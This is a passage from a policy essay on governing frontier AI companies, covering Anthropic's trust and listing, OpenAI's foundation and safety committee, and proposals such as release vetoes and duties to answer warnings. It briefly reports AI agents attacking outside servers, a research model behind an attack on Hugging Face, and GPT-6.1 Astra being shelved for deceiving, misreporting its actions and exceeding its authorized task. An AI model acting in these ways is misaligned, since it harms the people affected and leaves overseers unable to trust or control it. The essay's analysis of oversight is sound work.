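Industry influence is the most common worry about self-regulation. Mark would give each member company a seat on the board and add independent directors, subject to the supervising agency's approval. He concedes that companies might capture such a body but replies that they already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see, and that a formal process would include outsiders. His point about lobbying is fair, but board seats would give companies votes, while lobbyists can only try to persuade officials. The plan would answer the worry better if it gave outsiders a majority of the board, as FINRA does.

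Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes that a federal regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The group campaigns for AI regulation, and its plan would not allow the standards to fall below a level already reached. The government could also act against an imminent threat that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It would use the industry's knowledge without letting companies decide what is safe enough, but it needs an act of Congress and a regulator able to hire the necessary experts, and the United States currently has neither.

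Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. His objection has some merit, because the same testing cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing a model costs $2 million (a figure chosen for illustration), that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and 2 percent for one earning $100 million.

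The authority's founders can reply that a capability threshold would exempt most small companies, because their models would not be dangerous enough to need the tests. This would address the complaint about costs, as long as the threshold stays based on how dangerous a model is, but not the complaint about who writes the rules, because an exempt company would have no say in standards that might later apply to it. Giving smaller developers seats on the committee that sets the threshold would be a simple remedy.

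Open models are harder to set standards for, because their developers cannot watch for misuse or shut off a dangerous user. A rule that required developers to monitor accounts would exclude open models regardless of how dangerous they are. A rule based on results, such as a limit on how much help a model gives with a biological weapon, could apply to both open and closed models. Open models might still fail it more often, because users can remove their safeguards through further training. That would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also favor the three companies planning the authority, whose leading models are all closed. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if another body had set the limit.

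*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each renewed their calls for stricter rules. They pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. Those pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a loss voluntarily, but each company was acting on its own judgment. An outside authority would matter most when a company believed its model was safe and the examiners disagreed, and no developer has yet agreed to let the examiners decide.

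## Boards, trusts and foundations that can overrule management

For now, people inside each company decide whether to act on a warning. Suppose an intermediary reports that one developer's AI agents began attacking outside servers when given impossible tasks. A rival's safety team finds similar tasks in its own tests and asks to stop a training run that costs millions of dollars a day. The team has no power to stop the run itself, and the executive in charge refuses because another company is about to release a better model.

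A company's board can overrule its executives because it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the company's governance structure in 2023, points out that these arrangements push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic has given some of the stockholders' usual power to a trust, and OpenAI has given some to a nonprofit foundation.

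### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. A PBC's directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, states the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

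The duty to balance these interests leaves directors wide discretion. A board can lawfully release a model now or test it for two more months, as long as the directors are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and reach a decision a sensible person could defend. In an ordinary company, a director who wanted the extra tests would have to argue that they served stockholders in the long run. In a public benefit corporation, she can also cite the danger to the public, but she doesn't have to give it more weight than profit.

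Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting their interests. Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with other interests if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At its offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2 percent would have cost about $22 billion. The listing therefore let many more investors sue. But shareholders usually want the price to rise, so they are more likely to complain that directors gave up too much profit than that they took too many risks with public safety.

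### Anthropic's trust and its four directors

Anthropic decided that letting directors consider the public interest was not enough, because it gave them no incentive to do so. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. The trust holds one share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove those four. Its share has no economic value and generally carries no vote on anything else.

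The trust gained these seats gradually. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By October 2026 it had also appointed Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

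With that seat empty, the trust had chosen only three of six directors. Two of the other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break ties, so he could have decided the vote if the board had split evenly over whether to stop one of his projects. Anthropic may have dropped the tie-break when it listed, but the trust's appointees are a majority only when the trust keeps its seats filled.

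The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. If the trustees learned that management had ignored a serious warning, they could urge the board to act. To force action, they would have to remove the directors who sided with management, elect others and wait for the new board to vote. This process could counter a slow decline in standards, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be over before the vote.

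The trustees would also need to hear about the warning. Class T stock entitles them to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the certificate, found that Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. That notice would alert the trustees to a takeover, but they would depend mostly on directors and managers for news of a dangerous flaw in a model.

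The directors are closer to the work. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust appointed both of them, which should make it easier for them to disagree with management. But neither comes from AI research, so they would need someone to explain the technical evidence, and most of the people who could do that work for management.

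### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. This excludes investors from the choice but gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has struggled to keep members who specialize in AI safety. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, identified two such experts among the original five members, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny. By May 2024 both had left, and the trust had not yet replaced them. Christiano had joined the US government's AI safety institute. Newer members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal and foreign-policy scholar, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds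 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees need less safety expertise if they only select directors, since they can ask experts about a candidate. They would need more in a dispute over whether the board had misjudged a model, because they would have to weigh the technical arguments themselves.

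Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust's powers, together with either the board or the other stockholders. But because the structure was an experiment, Anthropic also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. The certificate examined by loops did not contain this override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

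How well the trust is protected depends heavily on whose votes count toward that majority. In 2024 the critique quoted a statement that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so could not help overrule the trust. The company's new Class N stock, mainly for strategic business partners, also has no votes except where the law requires them. But the prospectus describes another new class, Class E, which lets employees vote on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected against investors but much less so against the people who run and staff the company.

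### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders have little say in the company. Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

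Each founder who is still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore settle any ordinary stockholder vote, even if every other stockholder disagrees. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's. The first draft of the prospectus did not include the founders' share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date but will disappear once most of the founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

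These rules protect a cautious decision from angry investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus as also warning investors that the company's choices "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who later objects to a delayed release will find it hard to claim surprise. But the same rules protect a reckless decision by the founders, and then the trust's directors are the main check.

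Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a pause of a few months. Over a longer period, it needs much higher revenue, which depends on releasing better models. Its employees also own shares whose price they can now check every day, so a director who votes for a long delay has to consider whether the company's best researchers will stay.

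### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business through a for-profit subsidiary until a restructuring in October 2025. The business then became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. It also kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. New share sales can reduce the foundation's stake without affecting that right.

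| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All of them |
| Financial interest | None | About 26 percent of the company at the restructuring |
| Power over a release | Indirect, through its directors | Its safety committee can halt one |
| Overlap with the company's board | Trustees are a separate body | Nearly all its directors sat on both boards at the restructuring |
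| Outside check on changes | Large majorities of stockholders can overrule the trustees | Two attorneys general obtained commitments |

The OpenAI Foundation has more legal power than Anthropic's trust but is less independent of the company. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have been overruling themselves. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who lose nothing if the share price falls, the foundation also has money at stake. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, and a long pause could reduce what it has to spend on charity.

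The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states, and both obtained commitments before they let the restructuring go ahead. Delaware's terms included the following:

- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only its mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
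- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors get.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general secured similar safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The first Delaware term is considerably stricter than a PBC's ordinary duty because it excludes profit from consideration when safety is at issue. Public officials can also press OpenAI to keep its commitments, whereas at Anthropic the public has to rely on stockholders and trustees.

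The committee's clearest power is over releases. That power would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, but the committee can also review safety practices during development and could have asked how OpenAI contained its tests. The committee could have helped most in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity, but only if someone had told it about that activity.

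### November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had the legal power to overrule management and used it. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. Investors could not reverse the decision, because the nonprofit's directors owed them no duty to increase profits.

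Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The directors had full authority over the company, but they could not have run it without its staff. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

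It is unclear how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. Fortune describes it as reportedly due in part to them. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board found a breakdown of trust and said the old board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors cannot judge safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

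The board also gave staff very little explanation. Employees whose savings depended on the company had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not say what he had done. A board that could show senior researchers a specific finding from an outside evaluator would have had a better chance of keeping them.

When Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed. Anthropic's structure makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees can act only by changing the board, but it does not remove the pressure that brought Altman back. That pressure may be greater at a listed company whose employees own stock.

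Boards that protect a company's mission can also cause harm without being accountable for it. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, complained that the board's members could do whatever they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed". Unilever eventually bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company. Anthropic's provision for stockholders to overrule its trust reasonably addresses Fried's complaint, but it also gives the company a way to bypass the trustees.

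### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic's trust faced a quieter test in February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set out safeguards that had to be in place before the company's models became more capable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company's statement that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that, under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

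Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore object but had no vote. Outsiders do not know what advice the trustees gave.

The trustees may well have agreed with the change. A pause by Anthropic alone might do little for public safety if less careful developers continued. But when Anthropic launched the trust, one example it gave of the trust's role was making sure that leaders evaluated models carefully instead of prioritizing speed to market. Competition was the reason for the new exception, so the trustees' view would have been especially valuable. They could publish a short opinion whenever the company weakens a safety commitment, without needing any new legal power.

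On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Both could be true if Anthropic would hold back a model that failed its tests but would not slow down generally while its rivals continued. Amodei's promise is easier to change than the old policy because no procedure governs it.

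OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On September 28, it announced that it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

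Rai's account, including Jain's comments, does not identify who made the decision. The Safety and Security Committee could have ordered it, or management could have decided before the committee had to. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but weak evidence that the foundation can make an unwilling management do so. Management also had commercial reasons to wait, since businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for other incidents.

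OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one line with each major decision, stating which body made it and whether the committee had required anything. This would reveal no technical secrets, and other developers could see whether such a committee was worth copying.

### Internal audit and a veto over releases

Banks and other large companies have internal auditors who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the pausing scheme that Felstead analyzed, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need them too. An auditor could, for example, check whether the company had fixed a weakness that a rival reported, and take complaints from employees who were afraid to tell their managers. The internal teams and board committees promised in the White House accord follow a similar idea.

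For internal audit to work, a board committee has to hire the chief auditor, set the budget and approve any dismissal. Otherwise, an executive who dislikes a report can cut the auditor's staff. Schuett acknowledges that managers may still capture the auditors, who work in the same building and may want a promotion outside the audit team. Finding auditors with the right expertise is a harder problem. An accountant can learn to check who has access to model weights, but judging whether a test for deception is sound takes a researcher, and most researchers who could do that would rather build models than audit them.

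A board could go further by giving independent directors a veto over releases. On a board of seven, it normally takes four votes to stop a launch. If any two independent directors could stop it, management would have to persuade all but one of them. OpenAI's committee has a similar power, but few other companies have tried anything like it.

Directors with a veto are still part-time and see mostly what management shows them. Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests on a model and describes the 10 most reassuring in its board papers. A director may approve the release in good faith without knowing to ask about the other 30. She also knows that people will see the loss and blame her if she blocks a model that turns out to be harmless, while few will thank her for preventing an accident.

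Directors would use a veto better if they had a few technical staff of their own and could question embedded evaluators without executives in the room. Given what happened in July, a veto over releases should also cover the start of internal use. That would give directors more decisions to make and delay researchers more, so the company would need to limit the internal-use veto to models well beyond those already in use.

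### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. According to TIME, Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, wrote most of the charter.

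The promise addresses a real danger that two companies in a close race will both cut their safety tests short. But it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close and whether it is careful enough. A company that has raised billions of dollars to win can nearly always find a reason to think its rival falls short on one of these. Investors would also resist paying for a competitor's success.

An independent body could make the judgment instead. It would need confidential evidence about how close each company was, which an evaluator working inside several developers could gather. Antitrust law would then be a serious obstacle, because an agreement with a rival to stop competing would look like an output restriction. The two companies would probably need statutory protection before they could carry out the promise together.

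### A duty to answer warnings

A more modest reform would make the board responsible for responding to warnings. Each company would name a director to receive an intermediary's most serious warnings at the same time as the security team. The company would have to reply within, say, ten days, stating whether the weakness affected it and what it had done. The director would see the reply before it was sent and could ask the internal auditor to check it. If the company did not reply, the intermediary would write to the full board.

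INPO already does something close to this when it takes an unresolved problem to a utility's chief executive and then to its board. The Frontier Model Forum could add a similar rule to its sharing agreement, which currently places no published duty on members to act on what they receive. The intermediary could also publish the number of late replies each year without naming anyone.

Delaware law gives directors some reason to take such a system seriously, because they can be personally liable if they make no effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignore signs of trouble. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for hearing about food safety. Directors of an AI company who never heard about its models' failures could face a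 similar claim.

The same liability may make companies reluctant to accept the duty. A written warning addressed to a director proves that she knew, and a plaintiff could use it if the company failed to act in time. Lawyers might therefore advise members to oppose the system or to send replies that admit nothing. To reduce this risk, Congress could keep the replies out of private lawsuits while leaving the underlying facts open to discovery, so that a victim could still prove what the company had done. Also, a director who receives 50 warnings a month will start to sign replies without reading them. Limiting the duty to a few severe categories would reduce the number of warnings.
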